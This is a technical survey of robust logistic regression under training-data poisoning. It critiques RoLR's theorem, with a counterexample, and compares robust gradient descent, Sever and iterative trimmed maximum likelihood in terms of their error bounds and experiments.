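RoLR uses correlation as a proxy for closeness to β*. Let η be the average of y(β*·x) over the clean distribution. If the features are independent and normal with variance 1, then the average of y(β·x) for any β is η(β·β*), because the part of x perpendicular to β* is independent of the label and has mean zero. When β has length at most 1, its correlation is below the maximum by η(1 − β·β*), which is at least (η/2)‖β − β*‖². A β with nearly the maximum correlation must therefore lie near β*.

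Theorem 1 of the paper turns this into a bound. Let λ = n₁/n be the number of outliers per clean point, so that ε = λ/(1 + λ), and let a and b be a lower and an upper bound on η. With probability at least 1 − 4e^(−cn), for some constant c,

‖β̂ − β*‖ ≤ 2λb/a + (2(λ + 4 + 5√λ)/a)·√(d/n) + (8λσ²/a)·√((log d + log n)/n),

where σ² measures the spread of the features. The last two terms vanish as clean data accumulate. For features with σ² = 1 and no extra noise in the log-odds, Feng and colleagues take a = ⅓ sech²(½) ≈ 0.262 and b = ⅓ + ⅙ sech²(½) ≈ 0.464, where sech is the hyperbolic secant. The ratio b/a is about 1.77, so the limiting bound is 3.54λ.

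Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so Feng and colleagues call the bound non-trivial as long as 3.54λ ≤ 2, or λ ≤ 0.56. They give the breakdown point as 0.56/1.56, or 36%.

The comparison with 2 is too generous, because RoLR searches the whole ball, not only its surface, and can return β = 0, whose error is exactly 1. The paper mentions this trivial answer when it discusses the simulation. The bound beats it only if 3.54λ < 1, which means a poisoning level below 22%.

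The terms that vanish in the limit also add substantially to the bound at ordinary sample sizes. With 20 features, 1,000 clean points and λ = 0.1, the three terms are about 0.35, 6.1 and 0.3, so the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 6.8. It takes about 15,500 clean points to bring the bound below 2.

### Which features the argument allows

Feng and colleagues state the theorem for sub-Gaussian features with any covariance. But the central identity in their argument, that β has correlation η(β·β*), requires uncorrelated normal features with equal variances.

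RoLR fails when features have unequal variances, even without an adversary. For normal features with covariance matrix Σ, the average of yx points in the direction of Σβ*, not β*. Suppose two independent features have variances 1 and 4 and equal true weights. With unlimited clean data and no trimming, RoLR gives the second feature four times the weight of the first, an error of 0.53. RoLR limits the length of β. Plan and Vershynin correct for unequal variances by limiting the length of Σ^(1/2)β instead, but this requires knowing Σ or estimating it from data that may be poisoned.

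*One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements* (Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues, 2012) shows that features that are not normal cause a similar bias in the estimator without trimming. Its bound for sub-Gaussian features contains a term that more data do not remove. This term is proportional to the largest single weight in β*, so it is small when the weight is spread over many features and large when one or two dominate. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 at random, with true weights in the ratio 2 to 1. The estimated ratio tends to 2.2 to 1, an error of 0.04. If the features are +5 or −5 instead, the ratio tends to about 9.5 to 1 and the error is 0.36.

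The assumption that every feature has mean zero also rules out an intercept. Without an intercept, normal features centred at zero make yes and no outcomes equally common, so the theorem does not cover rare outcomes.

A smaller slip, apparently a misprint, is that Feng and colleagues omit a factor of ½ from their formula for η. By Stein's lemma, a standard normal variable g satisfies E[g f(g)] = E[f′(g)] for any smooth, bounded f. The average label at x is tanh(β*·x/2), so for standard normal features η = ½ E sech²(g/2), which is about 0.41. This value lies between their two bounds. Without the ½, η would be about 0.83, well above their upper bound of 0.464. Plan and Vershynin include the ½ in their proof, and Ai and colleagues give the value 0.41. The omission does not affect the figure of 3.54.

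### A threshold that shrinks as data accumulate

RoLR's threshold T tends to zero as n grows. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the filter would therefore discard more and more points. Feng and colleagues replied that their assumptions make the variance of the clean features shrink as well. The paper's formal definition does give each feature a variance proportional to 1/n.

Chen and colleagues use the same convention for linear regression and call it mere normalisation, which is correct there because they scale down the noise in the response along with the features. A logistic model has no noise term to rescale. If β* has length 1 and each feature has variance 1/n, then with 1,000 points a typical log-odds is about 0.03, and the labels are almost fair coin tosses. As n grows, each point becomes less informative, so the whole sample's information about each weight stays at about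 ¼. That corresponds to a standard error of about 2 per weight, while the whole vector has length 1, so no estimator could recover β* from such data.

The sensible reading is that features have variance 1, as in the paper's simulation, so the threshold scales up to 4√(log d + log n), which is 12.6 for 20 features and 1,000 clean points. Neither the published paper nor the set of replies to reviewers specifies which reading the theorem needs.

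The rescaled filter also has a flaw. Feng and colleagues take the threshold from a lemma about the largest value of a single feature, but they compare the threshold with the length of the whole feature vector, which grows like √d. With 400 features and a million clean points, the threshold is 17.8 and a typical clean point has length 20, so the filter keeps fewer than one clean point in a thousand.

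### A counterexample

The following example is not from the paper or its reviews. Suppose the clean features are independent and normal with variance 1, the case in which RoLR's argument should work. The adversary adds λn outliers, all at −Mβ* and labelled +1. They lie at distance M from the origin, on the side where −1 is the more likely label under the model.

For any β, write s for β·β*. Each outlier has y(β·x) = −Ms. If β leans towards β*, so that s is positive, the outliers all have negative values, and RoLR's score for β cannot exceed the sum over any n points one cares to choose. Choose all the outliers and a random (1 − λ)n of the clean points. The clean points average 0.41s, so leaving sampling error aside,

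score of β ≤ ns[0.41(1 − λ) − λM].

Once λM exceeds 0.41(1 − λ), every β with positive s has a negative score, while β = 0 has a score of 0. A β with negative s also has a negative score, because the score is at most the sum over the n clean points, which is negative for such a β. So RoLR never returns a β whose inner product with β* is positive, and its error is at least 1. In the large-sample limit, it returns β = 0.

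At λ = 0.1, a poisoning level of 9%, this happens for any M above 3.7. Even M = 2.1 is enough, because RoLR also trims the clean points that support β* most strongly. With 20 features, a typical clean point has length 4.5, so a filter on length could not remove these outliers without removing most of the clean data. The actual error is 1, whereas the limiting bound at λ = 0.1 is 0.35 and the full bound in Theorem 1 is 0.56 with a million clean points and 20 features.

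The theorem would still fail at λ = 0.1 if its left side were squared. That correction may be needed because the inequality between correlation and distance involves the squared error, but it only raises the limiting bound to √0.354, or about 0.6, which is too low.

An adversary who makes the outliers as large as the filter allows needs far fewer of them. With 20 features, 1,000 clean points and M = 12.5, the inequality holds with 33 outliers, a poisoning level of 3.2%. The filter admits larger outliers as the sample grows, so the share of outliers the adversary needs falls to 2.4% with a million clean points and tends very slowly to zero.

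The error in the argument seems to come from the change to the trimming rule. Feng and colleagues write that the clean points limit the effect of any outlier that survives trimming. This is true under the rule of Chen and colleagues, because a surviving outlier can be no larger in absolute value than some clean point that the rule dropped. RoLR's rule compares signed values instead, so an outlier of −40 counts as smaller than a clean point of 3, and only the filter limits how negative a surviving outlier can be.

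Chen and colleagues apply their safer rule to one feature at a time. This avoids the search over β, but the errors then add up across features. For a linear model with k relevant features, their bound on the damage from outliers grows as √k.

RoLR still has one weak guarantee in this setting. The n clean points are always among the possible choices, so a β that points away from β* has a negative score in large samples, whatever the outliers are. The estimate can collapse to zero or be perpendicular to β*, but it cannot point in the opposite direction, whereas a single outlier can reverse the maximum likelihood estimate. The error of RoLR is therefore at most √2.

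### The simulation

Feng and colleagues tested RoLR against ordinary logistic regression on 1,000 clean points with 20 independent standard normal features. They drew β* at random, scaled it to length 1 and added normal noise with standard deviation 0.5 to the log-odds. Each outlier had features drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 and the label opposite to the one β* predicts. They raised λ from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, which raised the poisoning level from 0 to 55%, and repeated each setting ten times.

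| Outliers per clean point (λ) | Poisoning level | Reported parameter error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | ordinary regression 0.06, RoLR 0.13 |
| 0.3 and above | 23% and above | ordinary regression about 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 33% | ordinary regression after RoLR's filter, above 1 |
| 0.8 | 44% | RoLR about 0.5 |

In a second experiment, the clean labels followed the sign of β*·x plus noise, and each fitted model was judged by its error rate on 1,000 clean test points. Ordinary regression began to break down at λ = 0.2 and reached an error rate of 0.8, worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. RoLR's error rate was about 0.4 as λ approached 1, which Feng and colleagues call satisfactory, although it is only about 0.1 better than guessing.

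These results are hard to reconcile with the settings in the paper. With 1,000 points and 20 standard normal features, each weight estimated by maximum likelihood has a standard error of about 0.07, so the error of the whole vector should be about 0.31, five times the reported 0.06. The added noise would make the expected error slightly larger.

The results with outliers are also hard to explain. A typical outlier in this simulation has a length of about 26. If the filter compares lengths with the rescaled threshold of 12.6, it removes practically every outlier, and ordinary regression after filtering should do as well as on clean data, but its reported error is above 1. If the filter instead checks one feature at a time, no value exceeds 10 and it removes nothing, which agrees with what Feng and colleagues told the reviewers. But the outliers then have an average y(β*·x) of about −4.6. By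 the inequality in the counterexample, this makes RoLR useless from λ = 0.1 onwards, yet the reported error at λ = 0.8 is only 0.5. The printed linear programme cannot have produced the results either, since it would have returned zero, giving an error of 1 throughout.

One reviewer asked what would happen if the outliers were less spread out and so less conspicuous, which is the case in the counterexample. Feng and colleagues answered that this was hard to predict because it would depend on how many outliers remained after trimming and how large they were. They did not add such an experiment to the paper's main simulation, which drew every outlier from the same wide range.

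### The reviews and the number of outliers

The conference published the reviews and the authors' reply. All three reviewers were favourable, and one called the mathematics "of high quality". One reviewer wrongly described RoLR as leaving out the points with the largest absolute contributions, which is Chen and colleagues' rule, and the reply did not correct this.

Two reviewers objected that the user must set the number of outliers in advance. One called the assumption convenient for the theory but more troubling in practice, and asked how sensitive the method was to the choice. The other wrote that the number is difficult to know and asked what happens when the user gets it wrong.

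Feng and colleagues replied that the user needs only an upper bound on the number, not its exact value, and can set that bound to half of all the points. They conceded that too high a number discards useful clean data, but said the resulting error is of order √(1/n), which would vanish in large samples.

Their theorem contradicts this. Declaring half the points to be outliers means λ = 1, which makes the limiting bound 3.54, larger than the largest possible error of 2. The term 3.54λ does not shrink with more data, so overstating the number of outliers weakens the guarantee at any sample size.

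The estimator itself does no better than the bound. Suppose the data are entirely clean, with standard normal features, and the user follows the advice. The values of y(β*·x) average 0.41, but RoLR discards the upper half of them, and the lower half average about −0.3. Every β except zero, including the true parameter, then has a negative score, so RoLR returns zero. In large samples, this starts to happen once the stated level passes about 27%, which is below the 36% of outliers that RoLR is supposed to tolerate.

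## Robust gradient descent and gradient filtering

RoLR fails because it uses only each point's length and one signed number to assess it. Two methods from 2018 use the point's whole gradient, (σ(β·x) − y)x. Both keep the ordinary logistic loss and change only how the fitting procedure combines the gradients. Their error guarantees hold for features with much heavier tails than RoLR allows, but the guaranteed error shrinks only as √ε.

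### The gradient as a mean

Ordinary gradient descent repeatedly averages the gradients of all the points and moves β a step against that average. In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) observe that this average estimates the mean gradient of a random clean point, so any robust mean estimator can replace it. The logistic loss needs no cap or taper, because the robust estimator limits the influence of poisoned points.

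Estimating a mean robustly is hard when there are many features. The median of each coordinate can be off by about ε in every coordinate, which adds up to an error of about ε√d. With 10,000 features and ε = 1%, that is 1. Prasad and colleagues use an estimator that Lai, Rao and Vempala published in 2016, which looks for the directions in which bad points could have shifted the average. Given the gradients at the current β, it works as follows:

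1. In each coordinate, find the shortest interval that contains a fraction of about (1 − ε)² of the values, and average the values inside it. These averages form a provisional centre.
2. Find the smallest ball around this centre that contains about (1 − ε)² of the gradients, and discard the rest.
3. Compute the principal components of the remaining gradients, which are perpendicular directions ordered by variance. Split the space into the half with the most variance and the half with the least.
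4. In the low-variance half, take the ordinary average.
5. In the high-variance half, go back to step 1 with half as many dimensions. When one dimension is left, use the average from step 1.

Steps 1 and 2 use the stated poisoning level to set how much data to keep. A user who states 5% keeps about 90% of the gradients at each cut, and one who states 10% keeps about 81%. Prasad and colleagues also propose choosing the level by a tournament among candidate fits.

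The ordinary average is safe in the low-variance half because bad points cannot shift an average without adding variance. To shift it by s in some direction, bad points that make up a fraction ε of the data must lie about s/ε away, which adds about s²/ε to the variance in that direction. At ε = 1%, a shift of 0.3 adds about 9. The ball in step 2 limits the total variance that bad points can add over all directions, so they cannot add much in more than half of them. In the low-variance half, the added variance is at most a constant multiple of the clean variance, so the shift is at most of order √ε. The algorithm runs for about log₂ d rounds. Their errors lie in perpendicular directions, so their squares add and the total error is of order √(ε log d).

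### From gradient error to parameter error

Suppose that every estimated gradient is within e of the true one. Suppose also that the expected clean loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature in every direction is at least some m > 0, and let M be an upper bound on the curvature. With a step size of 2/(M + m), an exact gradient step shrinks the distance to β* by a factor of at least (M − m)/(M + m). The error in the gradient adds at most 2e/(M + m), so

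new distance ≤ (M − m)/(M + m) · old distance + 2e/(M + m).

Repeating this brings the distance from β* down to e/m. The same bound holds where the estimated gradient is zero, because the true gradient is at most e there and grows at a rate of at least m with distance from β*.

Logistic regression has such an m only on a bounded set of weights. The curvature is the average of σ(β·x)(1 − σ(β·x))xxᵀ, which tends to zero as β grows because the fitted probabilities approach 0 and 1. For independent normal features with variance 1, the smallest curvature is about 0.14 when β has length 1 and 0.0012 when it has length 10. A gradient error of 0.01 then allows a parameter error of 0.07 in the first case and 8 in the second. Prasad and colleagues therefore fix a bounded set in advance and move β back to the nearest point of the set whenever a step leaves it. The set must contain β*, so the user needs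 an upper bound on the length of β* as well as a poisoning level.

This weakens one of the advantages they claim over an earlier estimator for normal features. That estimator's error grows with the length of β*, and they write that robust gradient descent avoids this. But the error of robust gradient descent still depends on the length through m, which falls roughly as the inverse cube of the length when the features are normal.

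Robust gradient descent can also fail because of where it starts. For linear regression, Prasad and colleagues prove that above a certain poisoning level, which depends on the starting point, an adversary can make any gradient estimator return zero at the first step, so the algorithm never moves. The same can happen in logistic regression. If β* has length 1, the features are standard normal and the algorithm starts from β = 0, the true gradient at that point has length 0.21. An adversary who can shift the estimate by that much can keep the fitted weights at zero.

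### The guarantee for logistic regression

The corollary for logistic regression assumes Huber contamination, clean labels that follow the logistic model, and features with mean zero and bounded eighth moments. This last condition means that for some constant C₈ and every direction v,

E[(v·x)⁸] ≤ C₈ (E[(v·x)²])⁴.

The general theorem, which covers other generalised linear models, also requires the expected response to vary smoothly with the weights. Logistic regression meets this requirement automatically because σ is bounded. If ε is below a constant C₁, then after t steps, with probability at least 1 − δ,

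‖β̂ₜ − β*‖ ≤ κᵗ ‖β₀ − β*‖ + (C₂ √(‖Σ‖ log d)/(1 − κ)) · (√ε + γ).

Here β₀ is the starting point, κ < 1 is the factor by which each step shrinks the distance, ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance of the features in any direction, and γ is the sampling error. With unlimited data, the error is of order √(ε log d). The printed bound omits the step size from the last term, although the proof includes it. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, the step size can be 4 or more, because M need not exceed ¼.

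Logistic regression may not need the assumption of bounded eighth moments. That assumption comes from a general argument that bounds the features and the residual σ(β·x) − y separately. A logistic residual is at most 1 in absolute value, so the fourth moments of the gradients are no larger than those of the features, and bounded fourth moments look sufficient. The bound on the residual also explains why C₁ does not depend on the number of features, d. In linear regression, by contrast, the gradients spread out as β moves away from β*, and the poisoning level that the theorem tolerates shrinks as 1/log d.

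The proof also splits the sample into T batches of n/T points, one for each step, because each β depends on the data used so far. Prasad and colleagues regard the splitting as an artifact of the proof and expect that a more careful argument could remove it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, γ falls below √ε once each batch has about d²/ε points, which is a million points per step with 100 features and ε = 1%.

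### A test on separable data

Prasad and colleagues tested the method on independent normal features with variance 1 and gave each clean point the label that β*·x predicts. To make outliers, they flipped the labels of one class and multiplied the variance of its features by d². They drew 10d/ε² points, which is 100,000 for d = 100 and ε = 10%, and measured the share of wrong predictions on clean test data.

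As the number of features grew, the error of maximum likelihood approached 1, meaning it got nearly every label wrong. A linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that ignores points it already gets right by a wide enough margin, ended up close to random guessing. The error of robust gradient descent grew in proportion to ε.

The error grew in proportion to ε, which is better than the √ε in the guarantee, but these outliers were easy to find. With 100 features, a typical clean point has length 10 and a typical outlier has length 1,000, so a simple filter on length would have removed them all. The clean data also fall outside the theorem, because no finite β* produces perfectly separable labels. The experiment can therefore test whether the method finds the right direction for the weights, but not the right size.

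### Sever

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, filter the data after a complete fit instead of protecting every step. Sever repeats the following:

1. Fit the model to the current data by any ordinary method.
2. Compute each point's gradient at the fitted weights and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these centred gradients vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix that has them as rows.
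4. Score each point by its squared component in that direction.
5. If the average score is below a threshold, stop. Otherwise draw a random cut-off between zero and the largest score, delete the points above it and go back to step 1.

Bad points that have moved the fit must stand out in step 3, because all the gradients sum to zero at the fitted weights. If 1% of the points are bad and the clean gradients average g, the bad gradients must average −99g. The variance of all the gradients in the direction of g is then at least 99 times the squared length of g. So if the variance in every direction is at most 4, the length of g is at most √(4/99), or about 0.2, and the fit is close to one that the clean data alone would support. In general, the length of g is at most of order σ√ε, where σ² bounds the variance of the clean gradients in every direction.

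The random cut-off limits how much clean data Sever deletes. Each point is deleted with a probability proportional to its score, and Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the bad points hold at least half of the total score whenever the average score exceeds the threshold. Sever therefore deletes at least as many bad points as good ones on average. The threshold depends on σ², so this version takes a bound on the variance of the clean gradients as input instead of a poisoning level. The version in the experiments deletes a fixed share of the points in a fixed number of rounds, and Diakonikolas and colleagues set that share from the true ε.

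The Sever paper also describes a form of robust gradient descent and gives reasons for preferring Sever in practice. Filtering takes more computation than a gradient step, and robust gradient descent filters at every step without keeping a record of which points it removed. Sever usually needs only a few fits. However, robust gradient descent makes slightly weaker assumptions about the clean data, because the set of well-behaved points may change with β.

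### What Sever guarantees for logistic regression

Sever's guarantee for logistic regression bounds the loss rather than the error in the weights. It holds under strong contamination and, unlike the guarantee for robust gradient descent, does not require the labels to follow a logistic model. The features must have a second moment of at most 1 in every direction, and not too many of them may lie near any one hyperplane. With about d/ε points, ignoring logarithmic factors, there is a 9/10 probability that the expected logistic loss on clean data is within order ε^(1/4) of the smallest possible. At ε = 1%, ε^(1/4) is 0.32, while a model that gives every case a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

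The exponent of ¼ comes from allowing weights of any size. For weights of length at most r, where r is at least 1, the excess loss is of order r√ε. In the SVM proof, Diakonikolas and colleagues set r = ε^(−1/4), which makes this term ε^(1/4), and show that restricting the weights adds no more than that to the excess loss. With a known, fixed bound on the weights, the excess loss is of order √ε.

A small excess loss can still leave a large parameter error. With curvature m, an excess loss of Δ allows a parameter error of √(2Δ/m), so ε^(1/4) in the loss becomes ε^(1/8) in the weights, or 0.56 at ε = 1% before constants. Combining steps of Sever's proof gives a better bound, although Diakonikolas and colleagues do not state it for logistic regression. They show that Sever stops at weights where the average gradient of the good points is at most of order √ε, and that the same is true at β*. Within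 a bounded set where the loss on the good points has curvature of at least m, two such weight vectors are at most of order √ε/m apart, which bounds Sever's parameter error. This bound has no √(log d) factor and requires far fewer points than robust gradient descent does. With 100 features and ε = 1%, d/ε is 10,000.

### The spam experiment

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on spam detection, using an SVM rather than logistic regression. The data were e-mails from the Enron corpus, with 4,137 training points, 1,035 test points and 5,116 features. An existing poisoning algorithm generated the outliers under 96 settings. The comparison methods either deleted points with a large distance from the mean, a large loss or a large gradient, or fitted the model to random subsets of the data.

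Without outliers, the test error was 3%. When the attacker added outliers equal to 1% of the clean data, Sever's worst error across all attacks was 7.3%, and the worst errors of the other methods ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. When the outliers equaled 3% of the clean data, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%.

That last result came from outliers masked by other outliers. An SVM gives zero gradient to any point that it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, so an outlier that the poisoned model already fits gets no score. After Sever deleted other outliers and refitted the model, the new model misclassified the masked ones, which made them easier to detect. Six of 48 attacks exploited this masking against two rounds of filtering. With a third round, the error was at most 7.4% on all six. Diakonikolas and colleagues added the third round after seeing these attacks, and an attacker who expected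 three rounds might find better ones. Logistic regression is vulnerable to the same kind of attack, because the gradient of a distant point is almost zero when the fitted model agrees with its label.

The theory does not explain these results, since it requires at least d/ε points, about 500,000 here. The results are still better evidence than the test of robust gradient descent, because the attacks came from an algorithm designed to do damage and they defeated several reasonable defences.

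### What the moment assumptions buy

These methods have an error of √ε because they assume so little about the tails of the clean data. If we know only that a clean distribution has mean 0 and variance 1 in some direction, 1% of its points could lie 10 standard deviations from the mean on one side. An adversary who deletes them shifts the mean by 0.1, which is √ε for ε = 0.01, and the remaining data look ordinary. If the fourth moment is no larger than that of a normal distribution, 1% of the points can lie at most 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, so the shift is at most 0.042. The same limit on the eighth moment reduces the maximum shift to 0.032. For a normal distribution, deleting the top 1% shifts the mean by 0.027.

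Weak moment conditions cover features that sub-Gaussian assumptions exclude, such as incomes with a log-normal distribution, but the constants can be large. A log-normal feature whose logarithm has variance 1 has a fourth moment 114 times its squared variance, compared with 3 times for a normal feature. Taking logarithms or capping extreme values before fitting may then be better than relying on the theorem.

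Robust gradient descent does better than √ε in one dimension, where the interval in step 1 of the estimator has an error of order ε^(3/4) when fourth moments are bounded. In higher dimensions it loses this advantage because its search over directions relies on variance, even though its theorem assumes eight moments, which by this reasoning should give a smaller error. If the clean variance could be anything up to 1, bad points can add 0.5 to a true variance of 0.5 without detection, which by the formula s²/ε shifts the mean by 0.07 at ε = 1%. Thinner tails alone do not change this. An algorithm given the clean covariance can detect a much smaller increase in variance and reach an error close to ε, but the covariance of logistic gradients depends on the unknown weights as well as on the features.

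Diakonikolas and colleagues report that every algorithm then known to estimate the mean with error of a smaller order than √ε either assumed something like normal data or needed a very large amount of computation. Ioannou, Pydi and Loh (2023), in *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method*, report that √ε is the best possible rate for linear regression when only fourth moments are bounded, but they knew of no lower bounds for other generalised linear models, including logistic regression. With sub-Gaussian features, trimmed maximum likelihood comes close to an error of order ε.

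### Sparse weights

Both methods need more points than features. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (Liu, Li and Caramanis, 2019) drops that requirement for models in which only k of the d true weights are nonzero. At each step, its algorithm sorts the gradients separately in each coordinate, discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values, set as a multiple of the stated level, and averages the rest. After updating β, it keeps only the largest weights, in a number proportional to k, and sets the others to zero so that errors do not accumulate in those coordinates.

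For sub-Gaussian features under strong contamination, the parameter error is of order

ρ² (ε√k log(nd) + √(k log d/n)),

where ρ = M/m. The second term is the usual sampling error for a sparse model, and it allows n to be far smaller than d. The first is proportional to ε, but its other factors are large. With k = 10, d = 10,000 and n = 1,000, it equals 51ε before the factor ρ², or 0.51 at ε = 1%. It falls below √ε only when ε is under 0.04%, which is less than one bad point in that sample.

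The factor √k comes from trimming each coordinate separately, as in the 2013 method of Chen and colleagues for linear regression. Liu and colleagues call their rate minimax optimal, but the lower bounds they cite are for data without outliers. They also cite a robust gradient estimator for sparse linear regression that avoids the √k. Its error is of order ε when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, and it needs about k² log d/ε² points.

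### Newton and accelerated steps

Newton's method chooses each step using the gradient and curvature of the loss, and Ioannou and colleagues estimate both robustly. After an initial phase, the number of steps grows as log log(1/ε) instead of log(1/ε). At ε = 1%, with logarithms to base 2, that is about 3 steps instead of 7. But with d features, the curvature matrix has d² entries, and running the mean estimator on them takes time of order d⁶ per step, compared with d³ for the gradient. With 100 features, each step takes about a million times as long.

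The error bound is also larger by a factor of d, unless the features satisfy an extra condition, such as any four of them being independent. At ε = 1% and d = 100, d√(ε log d) is about 21, whereas √(ε log d) is 0.21. Robust Newton steps therefore seem like a poor choice for logistic regression with more than a few features.

Acceleration takes less computation, because it only adds momentum from the previous step to the current one. Marchis and Loh (2025), in *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*, mostly study heavy-tailed data and privacy. They conclude that for smooth, strongly convex losses, momentum reduces the number of steps only by a constant factor.

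This constant may matter in logistic regression because it depends on M/m. With exact gradients, momentum reduces the number of steps from roughly proportional to M/m to roughly proportional to its square root. If the allowed weights have length up to 10 and the features are standard normal, M/m is about 200 and its square root is about 14. Under sample splitting, fewer steps would also mean larger batches. Whether momentum still helps under poisoning depends on how it handles inexact gradients. Prasad and colleagues raised this question about all faster methods in 2018.

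## Iterative trimmed maximum likelihood

Iterative trimmed maximum likelihood fits the model, drops the points whose labels are least likely under the fit, and refits. It is much simpler than robust gradient descent or Sever, and its error is guaranteed to be close to order ε when the features are sub-Gaussian. Awasthi and colleagues trace the heuristic back to Legendre, one of the inventors of least squares. Their 2022 analysis covers several kinds of regression, including logistic.

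### The loop

The user supplies a stated level ε, a radius R no smaller than the length of β*, and a stopping tolerance η. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Drop the εn points with the largest labels.
2. Start from β = 0.
3. From the remaining points, keep the (1 − 2ε)n whose labels have the highest likelihood under the current β.
4. Refit by maximum likelihood to the kept points, allowing only weights of length at most R.
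5. If the refit lowers the loss, averaged over the sample, by no more than η, stop and return the current β. Otherwise go back to step 3.

Step 1 protects against an adversary who makes labels enormous, which is possible when the labels are counts. When the labels are 0 or 1, it removes only points labeled 1, which doesn't help and does slight harm, and the proof for logistic regression doesn't use it. The examples below therefore skip step 1 and keep (1 − ε)n points in step 3.

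The loop cannot cycle, because neither choosing the points with the smallest losses nor refitting to them can raise the total loss of the kept points. Neykov and Müller prove this for an earlier version in *Breakdown Point and Computation of Trimmed Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Models*. In logistic regression, every point starts with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and no loss can be negative. With η = ε², the loop therefore stops after at most about 0.69/ε² rounds, which is 277 at ε = 5%. Neykov and Müller needed only four or five rounds.

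They also warn that the trimmed likelihood has many local optima, so they run the loop from many small random subsamples and keep the best result. Awasthi and colleagues run it once, starting from zero, and prove that any point where it stops is good enough.

### The guarantee

The theorem covers binomial regression, in which each label counts the successes in m trials that each succeed with probability σ(β*·x). It assumes label-only corruption by an adversary who has seen the whole sample, and sub-Gaussian features with mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlation. If ε is below some small constant, η = ε²/m and n is at least of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ

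‖β̂ − β*‖ ≤ C ε √(log(m/ε) log(1/ε)/m).

For logistic regression, m = 1 and the bound becomes C ε log(1/ε). The table compares this rate with the √ε rate of the gradient methods, omitting constants.

| Poisoning level | ε log(1/ε) | √ε |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.046 | 0.10 |

The required sample size is roughly where ordinary sampling error, √(d/n), falls to ε. With 100 features, that is 40,000 points at ε = 5% and a million at ε = 1%, again ignoring constant factors.

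The constant C depends strongly on R because, as in robust gradient descent, the loss is much flatter where the weights are large. Awasthi and colleagues treat R as a fixed constant, so the theorem doesn't show this dependence.

### Why the loop stops near the true parameter

The first half of the proof shows that the loop stops only at an approximate stationary point, meaning that a small move from β̂ towards β* would hardly lower the loss on the kept points. If such a move lowers the average loss at rate g, then a step of length 4g towards β* lowers it by at least 2g², because the curvature of the logistic loss is at most about ¼ here. The refit lowers the loss by at least as much as that step, and the loop stops only if the refit lowers it by no more than ε². So g is at most about 0.7ε when the loop stops. A slightly different calculation covers the case where β* is closer to β̂ than 4g.

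The second half shows that every approximate stationary point is close to β*. Let Δ be the distance from β̂ to β*, and let k be the smallest curvature of the loss on the kept clean points. If those points were a random sample, they would pull β̂ towards β* with a strength of at least kΔ, apart from sampling error. Two things can offset this pull: the trimming may have left an unrepresentative set of clean points, and the surviving bad points may pull the other way. At a stationary point the forces nearly balance, so

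kΔ ≤ distortion from selecting clean points + pull of the bad points + 0.7ε.

Sub-Gaussian tails bound both unknown terms. They make the clean sample resilient, meaning that leaving out any small share of it barely changes its averages. For a normal feature with variance 1, the 1% of points furthest from zero have an average square of 8.4, whereas a bound on the variance alone would allow 100. Resilience limits the distortion and keeps k from collapsing when the loop discards points. It also limits the features of the bad points, because label-only corruption leaves those features unchanged.

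The proof then uses the trimming rule to bound the residuals of the bad points. The loop keeps the points with the smallest losses, so the bad points that survive cannot have a larger total loss than the clean points discarded in their place. Multiplying the bounds on residuals and features limits the bad points' pull to order ε log(1/ε).

In the printed proof, the step from loss to residual fails at m = 1 because it takes the logarithm of y(m − y)/m, which is zero for both possible labels. This is easy to repair, since a logistic residual never exceeds 1 in absolute value and the influence of the bad points is therefore at most of order ε√log(1/ε), even without using the trimming rule.

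The same argument works if the loop discards nothing, so it doesn't show that trimming helps. Under label-only corruption with sub-Gaussian features, ordinary maximum likelihood within a ball of radius R has an error of order ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/n). At ε = 5% the first term is 0.09 before constants, smaller than the 0.15 in the theorem. Diakonikolas and colleagues likewise note in their 2026 work on linear regression that simple estimators suffice when the features are clean. Trimming matters much more when the labels are counts or continuous measurements, because one corrupted label can then be arbitrarily large.

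### Corrupted features and the covariance filter

If the adversary can change features too, the loop alone can fail badly. Suppose there is one normal feature with variance 1, the true slope is 1, and the adversary puts 5% of the data at x = 100 with the label 0. At β = 0 every label has a likelihood of one half, so the first selection is arbitrary and keeps most of the bad points. The first refit then has a slope of about −0.03, which gives each bad label a probability of about 96%. The clean labels have probabilities near 50%, and the lowest belong to points far from zero with the label that the true model predicts. The next round therefore keeps all the bad points and discards the clean points that best support the true slope.

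Awasthi and colleagues therefore filter the features before starting the loop, following *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2021). The filter comes from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019). It works much like Sever, but it ignores the labels and examines the features instead of the gradients. It first rescales the features so that the clean ones have variance 1 in every direction. It then removes or downweights points that lie far out along directions with variance clearly above 1, and repeats this until the covariance looks clean.

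Earlier filters examined only the single direction with the most variance, so an adversary could force d rounds by spreading bad points over d perpendicular directions. Dong and colleagues' filter scores all directions together, giving more weight to those with more variance, and its running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data. In the example above, the bad points add about 500 to a variance of 1, so the filter would find them immediately.

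Bad points that pass the filter can still have unusual features, but together they can add only about ε log(1/ε) to the variance in any direction. Resilience gives the same limit for genuine features, so the rest of the proof still holds and the error remains of order ε log(1/ε). By the shortcut above, ordinary maximum likelihood after filtering does at least as well. Pensia and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression by filtering the features and then using Huber's loss, which caps each residual much as the logistic loss does.

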